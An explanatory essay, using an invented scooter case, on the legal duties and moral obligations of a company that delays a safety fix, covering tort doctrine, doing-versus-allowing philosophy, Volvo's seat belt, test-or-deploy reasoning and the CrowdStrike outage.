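# When a company has a safety fix and delays deploying it: legal duties and moral obligations

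## What it means to hold a safety fix and delay it

A safety fix is a specific change to a product, its settings or its supply that would lower a known risk of harm. Companies often hold such a fix for months or years before their customers get it. They spend some of that time on testing and manufacture, but they may also delay the fix to protect sales. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury, largely determines whether the delay is lawful. Whether the delay is morally right is a separate question, though many of the same distinctions help answer both.

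In an invented case, a company sells an electric scooter that receives its software through the owner's phone. On steep hills, some riders pick up too much speed, brake hard and go over the handlebars. The company's engineers write an update that caps speed on steep descents, and for one season they compare 5,000 scooters that have the cap with 5,000 that don't. Downhill falls injure 30 riders with the cap and 50 without it. Riders with the cap also take 8 percent fewer trips, which reduces the company's income from its charging plan. The update is ready to send in March, but the managers delay it for a year. In October two riders, Ruth and Omar, each break a wrist in a downhill fall. Ruth bought her scooter two years earlier, before anyone had thought of the cap, and Omar bought his in July, during the delay.

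### The stages of a fix

A fix passes through several stages, and "delay" means something different at each.

| Stage | The speed cap at that stage | What delay means |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An engineer proposes it at a meeting | Nobody looks into it |
| Prototype | It runs on one scooter in the workshop | The company does not pay for a trial |
| Tested | The season's comparison is over | The company does not finish the work of fitting it to every model |
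| Ready to ship | The update needs only a manager's approval | The company holds back something it could release today |
| Shipped | The cap is an option in the app, off until the rider finds it | Riders who never open that menu go on without it |
| On by default | Every scooter has the cap unless its owner turns it off | Only scooters that never connect to a phone still wait |

A company that "had" a fix could have been at the stage described in any of these rows, and a great deal of work may separate one stage from the next. The stages are clearest for medicines, because regulators have made them formal steps. *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a California Supreme Court opinion in a dispute over HIV drugs, describes these steps. The first phase of human trials typically involves 20 to 80 people and gives a rough idea of dose and safety. The second involves up to several hundred patients.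 The third involves up to several thousand, lasts one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, estimates that 70 percent of drugs get through the first phase, 33 percent of those get through the second, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder get through the third. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter the first phase get through all three.

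The patients in that case accused the drug maker Gilead of shelving a safer drug after a 14-day trial with 30 people. A lower court had referred to a drug the company had already "invented". Groban objected that "invented" could refer to the day somebody conceived the compound, the day a laboratory made it, or the day it was first tested in animals or humans. The scooter company cannot raise a similar objection in March, because it has a season's data from ten thousand machines and (in this example) needs no regulator's permission. If the managers had dropped the cap when it was still a proposal at a meeting, they would face the much weaker complaint that they did too little research.

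### Negligence, strict liability and defects

An injured rider has two main ways to sue. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Strict liability does not depend on care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that drivers have a duty not to injure others negligently, while people who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure others "full stop". Strict liability for products lies between the two. The rider does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must prove that the scooter had a defect and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes, that the defect was there when the company sold it.

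Courts developed this kind of liability in the middle of the twentieth century, after factories had replaced workshops. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The customer cannot find out who on the assembly line was careless, or whether anyone was, and the manufacturer is better able to prevent such accidents and to spread their cost.

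A product has a manufacturing defect when a unit departs from its blueprint, as with the cracked bottle or a scooter that leaves the factory with a broken brake lever. It has a design defect when every unit follows the blueprint but the blueprint is less safe than the law requires. It has a warning defect when the company fails to tell users about a danger they would not see for themselves. The scooter company might have delayed a warning too, but the speed cap is a design change.

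Design defects are the hardest of the three to judge. As Zarella (2016) explained in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a concurring opinion in the Connecticut Supreme Court, a jury can compare a broken unit with the blueprint, but to judge the blueprint itself it needs something else to compare it with. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law that does not bind any court, therefore requires the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer and practicable version of the product that the maker could have sold instead.

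Commentators disagree about how far courts follow this requirement. Zarella saw a consensus that plaintiffs generally need to prove an alternative design, while Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted the requirement, though most weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some form. The disagreement matters less when the maker already has a tested fix, because the fix is an alternative design supported by the maker's own trial results, and a plaintiff would want to use it under either rule. The fix alone does not win the case, because the jury also considers how it affects the product's cost and usefulness, and losing 8 percent of trips is a real loss for some people.

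This weighing of risks against benefits also makes strict liability for product designs similar to negligence. According to Groban, a plaintiff in California who sues over a product's design must prove a defect under either theory, and only the negligence claim is available for the design of prescription drugs.

Because the cap is software, it is also unclear whether strict liability applies to it. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to products and negligence to services, often using tangibility to tell them apart. Sharkey argues that AI systems should count as products because they can do harm on such a large scale. At least one court has moved in that direction. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, treated a chatbot app as a product and let a design claim go ahead.

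### Three situations

Omar and Ruth have the same scooter and the same injury, yet their legal positions differ.

If a jury decides that the scooter without the cap is not reasonably safe, then the company sold Omar a defective product in July, when it already had the fix. Omar hardly needs to argue about delay, because his complaint is about the scooter itself. The cap is evidence that the company could have made the scooter safer.

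Suppose instead that the jury finds the scooter safe enough without the cap, because its brakes are good, anyone can see that a hill is steep, and very few riders fall. The scooter is then nondefective, meaning that it meets the legal standard of safety although it still carries risks. A scooter with the cap is a better product that could replace it, and Omar can complain only about the timing of the replacement. The Gilead case was like this, and the court found no duty to hurry the safer drug to market.

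Ruth's scooter raises a different problem, because courts generally judge a defect as of the date of sale, and nobody had thought of the cap by then. Ruth could argue that a competent maker would have thought of it sooner. Her stronger complaint is probably that the company later knew of the danger, could reach the scooter through her phone, and did nothing. A maker's obligation after it has sold a product is called a post-sale duty. Sharkey reports that the Restatement recognises a duty to warn customers after the sale when the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk. A duty to repair the product would be more demanding.

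The situations can overlap. If the scooter was defective in July, the company could also have repaired Omar's before October.

### Where delay enters a negligence claim

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. California's civil code imposes a general duty of care, but Groban notes that it falls on those who have created a risk or made the injured person's position worse. It is easier to argue that the company created the risk of the fall by putting the scooter on the road than that it created a risk by failing to release something better. The managers will describe the cap as a benefit they had not yet provided, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common law of torts does not generally protect a person's interest in receiving help.

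Most of the argument about delay belongs under breach. A court compares what the managers did with what a reasonable company would have done, given what it knew or should have known at the time. The relevant evidence includes dates, trial reports and the minutes of the meeting where the managers chose the later March. Sincerity counts for little. In the leading English case, a farmer learned that a hayrick might catch fire, did what seemed best and made the danger worse. The court accepted that the farmer had acted in good faith but still held him liable for the damage to the neighbours' cottages. Managers who honestly believed that a year's wait was sensible would face the same objective standard.

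Ruth and Omar can easily show damage, since a broken wrist plainly counts. Thousands of other people rode scooters without the cap all year and did not fall. They ran the same risk for the same reason, but ordinarily they have no negligence claim. A company that delays recklessly owes no damages in negligence if, by luck, nobody is harmed, which is one reason the legal answer does not settle the moral question.

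### Would this rider have escaped the fall?

Causation has two requirements. The injury must not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Foreseeability is not very hard to show once the managers have read the trial results. The first requirement is harder to meet, because a court has to consider what would have happened if the company had released the cap on time.

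On the trial figures, about 20 of every 50 riders who fell without the cap would have escaped injury with it. If a court knows nothing else about Ruth, the chance that she is one of them is 40 percent. A plaintiff in a tort case must show that each element is more probable than not, so on these figures alone every injured rider would lose. Yet the same figures suggest that the delay hurt about 20 people for every 5,000 scooters in a season, so the company can be fairly confident that it injured some of its customers.

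The details of Ruth's fall can change the odds that the cap would have prevented it. If the scooter's log recorded her braking at 38 kilometres an hour on a slope where the cap would have held the scooter to 20, the odds are much higher than 40 percent. If she hit gravel at 15, the cap would have made no difference.

Judges have disagreed about how much doubt to tolerate, as two American drowning cases show. In *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain who could not swim fell overboard. The barge carried no life buoy, and by the time his wife had fetched a rope from the cabin he had gone under. The jury found against the railroad that owned the barge. The appeal court, in an opinion by Judge Ward, reversed because nobody could show that the wife would have reached a buoy sooner, thrown it accurately and saved him. It called the jury's finding "pure conjecture and speculation".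 In *Kirincich v. Standard Dredging Co* (1940), a deckhand drowned after the crew's thin ropes missed him, once by only two feet. Judge Clark, writing for another appeal court, thought the deckhand might have caught hold of something larger that floated, and held the employer liable. He reasoned that a civil court should not insist on certainty where it is impossible. Ruth would do far better before Clark than before Ward, although a speed log is firmer evidence than either drowning case offered.

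How far the fix had progressed also matters. The update was ready to ship, so if the company had sent it in March, it would have reached Ruth's scooter long before October. If the managers had stopped at a prototype, Ruth would also have to show that the trial would have succeeded and that the company would have finished the work in time. Groban gave several reasons why a drug at an early stage might never reach a patient. It might fail in its large trials, the FDA might refuse it, or the patient's doctor might prefer the old drug.

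After a fix ships, someone may still have to switch it on. The nearest precedent is *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol and Co Ltd* (1962), in which a steel worker in Scotland fell seventy feet from a tower. His employers had supplied no safety belt, but the House of Lords rejected the claim because the evidence was that he would not have worn one. Lord Reid accepted that a court would normally start by assuming that a reasonable man uses the safety equipment he is given, but he held that evidence of the man's habits could displace that assumption, as it did here. If the company would have released the cap only as an option in a menu, its lawyers can ask whether Ruth ever opened the menu. If the cap would have been on by default, they have the weaker argument that she would have turned it off.

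### Two meanings of "duty to mitigate"

Critics of a delay often say that the company had a "duty to mitigate", but to most lawyers the phrase refers to the injured party, who in contract and tort cannot recover losses that reasonable efforts would have avoided. If Ruth refuses ordinary treatment and her wrist heals badly as a result, the company may not have to pay for the extra harm. A speaker in *Compensatory damages* (Oxford University Press) says this is "not a duty in the ordinary sense", and gives the example of a lecturer who loses one university post and turns down another that is just as good. Nobody can force the lecturer to accept the second post, and the only consequence of refusing it is a smaller award.

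The other meaning concerns the party that creates or controls the danger. Groban uses the word this way when discussing what a church could have done to "mitigate the danger" of sending visitors across a busy road from its car park. European legislation makes such mitigation a duty. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires certain large online services to assess the systemic risks they pose and then take measures to mitigate them. From here on, "duty to mitigate" means a company's duty to reduce a risk it knows of, as distinct from Ruth's duty to look after her wrist, which begins only after the fall.

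## Is withholding a fix a way of harming people or a failure to help them?

The managers of the scooter company had the speed cap ready in March and held it back for a year. Someone who thinks this was wrong, whatever a court would decide, could argue like this:

1. The company's scooters expose riders to a risk of injury on steep hills.
2. The company can remove much of that risk at modest cost.
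3. Nobody else can remove it.
4. The extra profit from waiting does not justify leaving riders exposed.
5. So the company must release the cap promptly.

People can dispute every premise, and the argument also needs a moral rule to get from the premises to the conclusion. That rule could be against harming people, or it could be that people should help others when helping requires little sacrifice. Most people treat the rule against harming as much stricter. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a driver is taking five people to hospital for an antivenom that will save their lives. It seems wrong for the driver to run over someone blocking the road, even if the five will die otherwise. So lost revenue is a poor excuse if the managers are harming riders, but if they are only failing to help, they can at least ask how much help they owe.

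### Harming and standing by

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a scheme by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a person can start the sequence of events that leads to a harm, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or stand by. Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it. Whether the person moves does not determine whether they do or allow harm, since an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it. So the managers cannot clear themselves merely by pointing out that they did nothing with the update.

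Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who goes in to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that it takes a stronger reason to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, but that a person with no good reason may be equally bad either way. If Quinn is right, the managers still need a decent reason for waiting a year, even if they can show that they only allowed the falls.

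Omar bought his scooter during the delay, so in his case the company probably did more than stand by. The managers may call the delay an omission, since they failed to send an update, but between March and October the company also built scooters, advertised them and sold one to Omar. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a judgment about when injured people can sue the police, discusses a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake. Forgetting the handbrake looks like an omission, but the judges considered the whole activity of driving. The damage would not have happened if the driver had never driven, so the driver made matters worse. Selling scooters is also an activity, and leaving out the cap is part of it.

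This kind of comparison can help a manufacturer too. A patient who takes a drug with bad side effects may be far better off than one who takes no drug, and the judges in the Gilead case disagreed about whether the company had created its patients' risk at all.

The managers' best reply to the first premise is probably that riders expose themselves to the danger. Omar is an adult, he chose the scooter and he could see the hill. This reply is somewhat persuasive for dangers that buyers understand. But Omar had not seen the trial results, so he did not know how often riders fell, or that the company could prevent about 40 percent of the falls and had decided to wait. He accepted the risk of riding a scooter, but it is harder to argue that he accepted the extra risk of riding one without the cap.

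Ruth bought her scooter before anyone had thought of the cap, and the company sold her nothing during the delay. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem as "letting yourself do harm". In the morning, a woman puts poison in a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. If she fails to warn him, she isn't exactly poisoning him again, but she also differs from a stranger who happens to know about the tea. Hanna, one of the philosophers who raised the problem, considered what the woman may do to prevent the death. If she can either warn the man or save five other people from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, although normally she ought to save five people rather than one. Yet if someone is lying unconscious across the only road to the teapot, she may not drive over that person to deliver a warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Her duty seems stricter than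 an ordinary duty to help and weaker than the duty not to harm.

Ruth's claim on the company seems to fall somewhere in the same range, though the company is in a better position than the poisoner because it meant no harm. Charlotte Unruh's example of past carbon emissions is a closer match, because people released much of that carbon before they understood the danger and now have to decide what to do about it.

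### Taking protection away

Suppose the company had released the cap in March, noticed the drop in trips and removed the cap with a second update in June. In Foot's scheme this is removing a barrier, so the company would only have allowed the falls that followed. A similar case makes that hard to accept. Someone leaps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath and leaves to do other work, and an enemy of the falling person pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed that person. In another case, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save lives in a remote village, so he phones to stop the payment. He too withdraws protection, but he seems only to have let the villagers die.

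McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, tried to explain why the two cases differ. On his account, people who withdraw protection kill, rather than merely let someone die, unless they provided the protection themselves and it either needs their further effort to last or has not yet begun to work.

On this test, the company would do harm by removing the cap in June, because the cap is already in Ruth's scooter and works by itself. The company would only allow harm if it closed a telephone line on which its staff advised nervous riders, or if it left the update on its server, where the update has never protected anybody. Managers who ship a fix and take it back therefore come out worse on McMahan's test than managers who never ship it, even if equally many riders fall.

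The managers should not take much comfort from this, because the net and the accountant's payment protect people from dangers that someone else created or no one did, whereas the company built the scooter. McMahan also doubted how much such distinctions could matter. He found it hard to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole life that someone else loses.

### How much must a rescuer give up?

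Even if the managers were only failing to help, they may have had a duty to help. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that if he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes would get muddy. He defended a demanding general principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also gave a milder version, which requires people to act only when the outcome is very bad and they can prevent it without sacrificing anything morally significant.

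T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle is closer to ordinary opinion. Under this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when the rescuer can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Scanlon also takes account of rescues a person has already made, so that the sacrifices do not add up without limit. Barry (2012), in *How Much for the Child?*, likewise argues that even someone standing in front of a dying child ordinarily has to make only a moderate sacrifice. The exceptions that require a much larger sacrifice involve undue risk or the sharing of sacrifices.

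A broken wrist is bad, though probably not the dire plight that Scanlon had in mind. Some riders who go over the handlebars will be injured more seriously. The company has already paid for the update, and deploying it would lose the company the income from 8 percent of trips. That loss looks moderate unless the company is close to bankruptcy. Lawyers make a similar comparison with the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent.

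A more serious doubt about the second premise is that riders bear some of the burden of the cap. They take fewer trips with it, perhaps because it makes the scooter slow or dull, and some would rather keep the speed and accept the risk. Schlossberger discusses the same problem in the case of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was prone to rupture in collisions above 20 miles an hour. A Ford memo estimated that a protective shield would cost $11. Schlossberger asks whether Ford should have installed the shield or respected buyers' autonomy by making it optional.

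With software the choice is less stark, because the company can turn the speed cap on for everyone and let riders turn it off. Some riders like to go fast, which is a good reason to include the off switch but no reason for the managers to keep the cap from Ruth, who might have wanted it.

### Who else could have prevented the falls?

Riders can go slowly, a regulator can set a speed limit, and a rival can sell a scooter with its own cap. Singer thought that other possible rescuers made no real difference to a person's obligation, so someone who notices a drowning child has the same duty when others are standing around the pond doing nothing. He accepted that it matters whether others have already helped or probably will. But nobody else was about to help Ruth. Only the company could send the update to her scooter, and she could not respond to trial results she had never seen.

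The argument may not need the premise that the company is the only possible rescuer. Someone who spills oil on a public path has to clean it up even if the neighbours could do it too. Being the only possible rescuer matters most when a company did nothing to cause the danger, because it may then explain why the company has a duty that others lack.

Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, made an argument of this kind about AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. He argued that firms with a unique competency to rescue the victims of a catastrophe have a moral obligation to devote substantial resources to their best efforts at rescue. The minimum he proposed is the largest of four figures: the firm's spending on social initiatives in the most recent year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national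 average. He allowed firms in financial difficulty to spend less.

The proposal is admirably specific, but all four figures describe what firms already spend, so the minimum doesn't depend on the number of victims or the cost of the rescue. The proposal also applies only to catastrophes, so it does more for patients who cannot get a medicine than for people injured in scooter falls.

Some people doubt that companies can have duties of rescue at all. The case for such a duty is that it has a "built-in limit" and does not require a firm to change its purpose. But at a seminar reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, one participant objected that firms "are not passers-by" and that the obligations belong to their owners. Another asked why an individual shouldn't buy the medicines instead. That is a fair question about medicines already on sale, but no individual can buy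 an update that the company has not released.

### Whose money is it?

The best-known case for putting profit first is *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), which described a corporate executive as an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. Friedman argued that executives who use the business to pursue social goals are spending the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the employees' if wages fall. He compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought only a government should do. He added that running a company does not make anyone an expert on problems such as inflation.

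Managers who wanted to protect the company's income could use most of this reasoning, except the point about expertise, since nobody knows more about the scooters than the company does.

They would also have to respect the limits Friedman set. He wanted executives to conform to society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and to compete without deception or fraud. If ethical custom condemns a seller who knows of a danger, has the remedy ready and keeps quiet, then an executive who follows Friedman has to release the cap. A company that advertises its scooter as being as safe as possible while withholding the trial results is deceiving its customers. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter, concludes that Friedman and his critics differ largely over what ethics requires.

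Friedman probably didn't think it required very much. One of his examples of improper spending was reducing pollution by more than the law requires and the company's interests justify, although pollution can injure people who never agreed to it. But his argument is about what an agent may do with the owners' money, so it cannot show that the owners themselves had no duty. Suppose Ruth had bought her scooter from a sole trader who held back the cap to protect revenue. If that would be wrong, it would still be wrong if the trader formed a corporation and hired a manager to do the same thing.

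People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what "promptly" means. The company could reasonably spend some weeks on a staged rollout, releasing the cap to a small share of riders first and then to more if no problems appear. It is much harder to defend a year in which nobody works on the update.

### Changing who made the danger and who owns the fix

The scooter company made the risky product itself, and that gives its riders a strong complaint. Other facts would change the complaint.

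If speeding scooters could hit pedestrians at the bottom of the hill, the company probably owes those pedestrians more than it owes its customers, though a company that thinks in terms of customer service might suppose it owes them less. They never chose the scooter, they get nothing from it, and they cannot turn on the cap. The source of the danger matters much more than whether the victims paid the company anything. The company's scooters endanger the pedestrians, whereas the patients in Dunfee's example are in danger from a disease that no drug company gave them.

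Suppose a small firm invents the cap and plans to sell it to every scooter maker, but the company buys the firm and shelves the invention. This is worse than never having invented a cap, because riders would have been safer without the purchase. On McMahan's test the company does harm, since someone else was providing the protection, although the company could answer that it became the provider when it bought the firm. Much depends on what the small firm would have done if no one had bought it. If it was about to go bankrupt with the cap unfinished, the purchase deprived no one of protection.

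Patents raise the same problem. Suppose a rival's scooters cause the falls, and the company holds a patent on the only cap that would work on them. If the rival shows no interest in the cap, the company is at most failing to offer help. If the rival wants to fit the cap and the company threatens to sue, the company is preventing a rescue. The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, morally equivalent to allowing harm, except that it is worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person blocking them. The company owns the patent, which counts in its favour, but the engineers and factories are the rival's.

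The company can also argue that fewer people would invent safety fixes without patents. That is a good reason to let it charge for a licence, but a weak one for letting it refuse to sell one at any price, unless it is about to supply the cap itself.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo faced a choice of this kind with the three-point seat belt. In the late 1950s its cars had anchorages for a two-point diagonal belt, whose buckle sat at rib height and could injure the organs behind the ribs. The engineer Nils Bohlin designed a belt that crossed both the chest and the hips and could be fastened with one hand. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by the German patent office (DPMA), dates the Swedish patent application to 29 August 1958. Volvo writes that it "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates that decision to about 1963, so other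 manufacturers may have waited several years for permission.

Some of Volvo's own customers also had to wait for the belt. The company introduced it in Nordic markets in 1959, but in the United States and several other countries only in 1963, after sled tests and trial crashes. Volvo says the first buyers were sceptical of the belt. People hold Volvo up as a model of sharing, but a four-year gap between markets would look bad in many lawsuits.

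It is difficult to tell how much good the sharing did. Volvo's *A heritage of safety innovations* cites an estimate that over one million lives have been saved because the company waived its patent rights. Priceonomics attributes the same figure to Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, but as an estimate of the lives saved by the belt itself. The belt's effect is not the same as the waiver's, because without the waiver rivals might have paid for a licence or found another design. Permission to copy the belt also did not ensure that people wore it. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and made drivers wear them from 1976, but the share of people who did so rose from around 60 percent to over 90 percent only after fines began in 1984.

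Priceonomics also notes that giving the design away suited Volvo's brand, and that hoarding it would have hurt the company's reputation for safety. Friedman would not have objected, since he accepted good works that serve a company's long-run interest. Volvo probably did more than it had to, because it could have charged a reasonable fee. A company can give away an important fix and prosper, as Volvo did, but a firm whose only asset is one patent might not be able to.

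### The common-law rule on rescue

A person who leaves Singer's child in the pond is usually not liable in tort. Judge-made common law imposes no general duty to protect other people from harm. The UK Supreme Court explains this by distinguishing making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, and it asks what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing.

Two of the older cases it discusses show how much this matters in complaints about delay. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a high tide broke a sea wall and flooded some land. A public authority repaired the wall so inefficiently that the flood lasted 178 days, when reasonable skill would have ended it in 14. The authority was not liable to the landowners, because the land would have been under water just as long without its help. In a case from Hampshire, a fire brigade arrived at a burning building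 and turned off the sprinklers. The fire spread and destroyed the premises, and the brigade was liable, although it would not have been if it had never turned up. A company that is slow to fix somebody else's dangerous product resembles the authority in *East Suffolk*, while one that disables a working protection resembles the fire brigade.

American law also starts from the rule that defendants have no duty of care for risks they did not create, as the heading of § 37 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm)* indicates. Both systems make exceptions for special relationships. For example, an opinion in a 2013 Iowa Supreme Court case describes the duty of businesses open to the public to take reasonable care of people who fall ill or are endangered by third parties on their premises. Ruth was on a public hill, so this exception would not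 help her.

Ruth might have a stronger argument if the company had promised a fix. In *Kent v Griffiths*, an English case, a doctor called an ambulance for a woman with asthma at 4.25 in the afternoon. In response to two further calls, the ambulance service said the ambulance would arrive within minutes. It came at 5.05, and by then she had stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held that the service had assumed responsibility for her, and accepted that someone would have driven her to hospital in time without the false assurances. Ruth could make a similar argument if the scooter company had told riders in March that a safety update was coming within days, and she had kept riding for that reason.

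English lawyers have also proposed a duty for anyone who prevents another person from giving help. It would be useful against a company that enforces a patent or shelves a fix it has bought. The UK Supreme Court treats preventing help as one way of making matters worse. But the textbook writers who proposed the principle cited no case as direct support, and they have since expressed reservations about it.

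The exception that suits Ruth best concerns people who have created a risk. Nora Freeman Engstrom quotes the American Law Institute's version in a Jotwell review of recent research on the exception. People whose conduct puts others in continuing danger of physical injury must take reasonable care to prevent the injury or make it less severe. This applies even if the conduct was blameless, provided that the injury is characteristic of that conduct. Engstrom gives the example of a man who lends his car to a neighbour on a Friday, believing that it is in good repair. That evening his wife tells him that the brakes were sluggish. He says nothing, and on Saturday the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. The man can be liable even though he was blameless when he lent the car.

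The rule has limits. If a man takes a friend to a basketball game and the friend falls down the stairs, the rule does not require the man to help, because falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of going to basketball games. The rule also requires only reasonable care, and sometimes doing nothing is reasonable. Ruth's case fits within these limits fairly easily. Going over the handlebars on a steep hill is a characteristic risk of a scooter that picks up too much speed, and the company learned how to reduce that risk while she was still riding.

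Her lawyers might nevertheless struggle to find a precedent. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, 2025) counts 31 American jurisdictions where at least one court has applied the rule and none has rejected it, but also finds that courts often fail to mention the rule when it is relevant. Engstrom, reviewing an earlier draft, writes that courts cite it frequently only in Texas and West Virginia, and that fewer than ten cases in any other jurisdiction have relied on it. She suggests that many judges and lawyers may not know it exists.

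## How sure must a company be that the fix works?

When the scooter company's managers held back the speed cap, they had a season of data suggesting that it prevented falls. Many companies have to decide with far less evidence. A fix that looks good in testing may do nothing in use, or it may injure people who would have been fine without it, so a company with real doubts can have a good reason to wait. How good that reason is depends on what the company knows, what it could find out, and how many people get hurt while it waits.

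### What it means to know

Lawyers use "knew" in several senses. The scooter company has actual knowledge of the falls if its managers have read the accident reports. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonably careful company would have found out, for instance by opening the letters that injured riders had sent. Constructive knowledge is usually enough for negligence, which is why judges talk about what a defendant "knew or should have known". Wilful blindness is a deliberate failure to find out, as when a manager suspects that the cap works and cancels the trial so that nobody can prove it. Courts often treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge, because otherwise people could escape any rule that requires actual knowledge by refusing to look.

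A company that understands a danger may still know little about the remedy, but constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known, applies to remedies too. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), on how British patients caught HIV and hepatitis from blood products, gives an example. In November 1984 a senior health official, Edmund Harris, hesitated over a plan to heat a blood product to destroy the virus that causes AIDS, partly because a test for screening donors might soon be available. The Inquiry wrote that Harris "knew, or should have known" how poorly such tests had done before. The first tests for hepatitis B had detected only about a third of infected samples, and the next generation still missed a third. Even if Harris never thought about those figures, someone in his post should have.

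### Testing first or deploying at once

Suppose a fix works with probability *p*. If it works, it prevents *b* injuries a month. If it doesn't, it causes *h* injuries a month for the *m* months before the company withdraws it. A proper test would take *t* months.

A company that tests first loses the benefit of the fix during the test. That costs *b·t* injuries if the fix works, or *p·b·t* on average. A company that deploys at once causes *h·m* injuries if the fix is bad, or (1−*p*)·*h·m* on average. Deploying at once is therefore better when

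*p·b·t* > (1−*p*)·*h·m*

Before its trial, the scooter company has 50,000 scooters on the road. The cap has worked well on a few scooters in the workshop, and the engineers give it a 70 percent chance of working. If it works, it will prevent 40 falls a month. (The trial later showed 20 fewer falls per 5,000 scooters, which is the same rate if the season lasted five months.) If the cap slows the scooter with a jerk, it will cause 60 extra falls a month, and the company will need two months to notice and withdraw it. The trial will take five months.

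| Situation | Average injuries from testing first | Average injuries from deploying at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.7 × 40 × 5 = 140 | 0.3 × 60 × 2 = 36 | Deploy |
| The engineers are only 20 percent confident | 0.2 × 40 × 5 = 40 | 0.8 × 60 × 2 = 96 | Test |
| Nobody would notice the trouble for a year | 0.7 × 40 × 5 = 140 | 0.3 × 60 × 12 = 216 | Test |
| A good test takes two weeks | 0.7 × 40 × 0.5 = 14 | 0.3 × 60 × 2 = 36 | Test |

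Given the figures in the top row, the company should deploy the cap whenever it thinks the cap has more than a 37.5 percent chance of working. That threshold is low enough that the company should arguably have released the cap before running the trial.

The rule assumes that every injury is equally bad, that the test is infallible, and that a fix either helps or harms, when some fixes do both. It also gives no extra weight to injuries that the company inflicts. People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it could count each fall caused by the cap twice. The right-hand side in the top row would then be 72, and deploying would still be better.

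The rule also shows why the managers were wrong to wait a year. Nobody was running tests after March, so *p* did not change, and any remaining chance of the cap malfunctioning would be the same the following March. Meanwhile, the company gave up a year of prevented falls.

A staged rollout changes the figures on the right. If the company first sends the cap to 2,500 scooters, a bad cap causes three extra falls a month instead of 60. The company can compare those scooters with the other 47,500, which should help it notice trouble sooner. Leaving the other riders without the cap for a two-week first stage leads to only about 13 additional falls on average. So if two weeks are enough to expose a bad cap, staging is better than either a full trial or an immediate release to everyone.

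Two weeks may not be long enough to detect a problem. Among riders of 2,500 scooters without the cap, about five would fall each month. If the cap raised that to eight, the company could easily mistake the increase for chance. With a small first stage, the company is likely to catch faults that affect nearly everyone but may miss rare ones.

A company also has reason to test more when a fix could cause irreversible harm, because withdrawing the fix does not help the people it has already injured. If the company cannot withdraw the fix at all, *m* becomes the remaining life of the product instead of the time it takes to notice a problem, which is another reason for more testing. But the harm that the fix would prevent can also be irreversible, which is a reason to deploy it sooner.

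### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft figure cited in TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike sends its customers frequent small updates so that its software can recognise new kinds of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released this one at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new techniques.

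A small mistake caused the crash. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had introduced a template in February for detecting a certain type of attack. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that used it supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field, as did the first several updates that used the template. The July update was the first to require a particular value there. The software looked for a 21st input, read past the end of its list and crashed the system.

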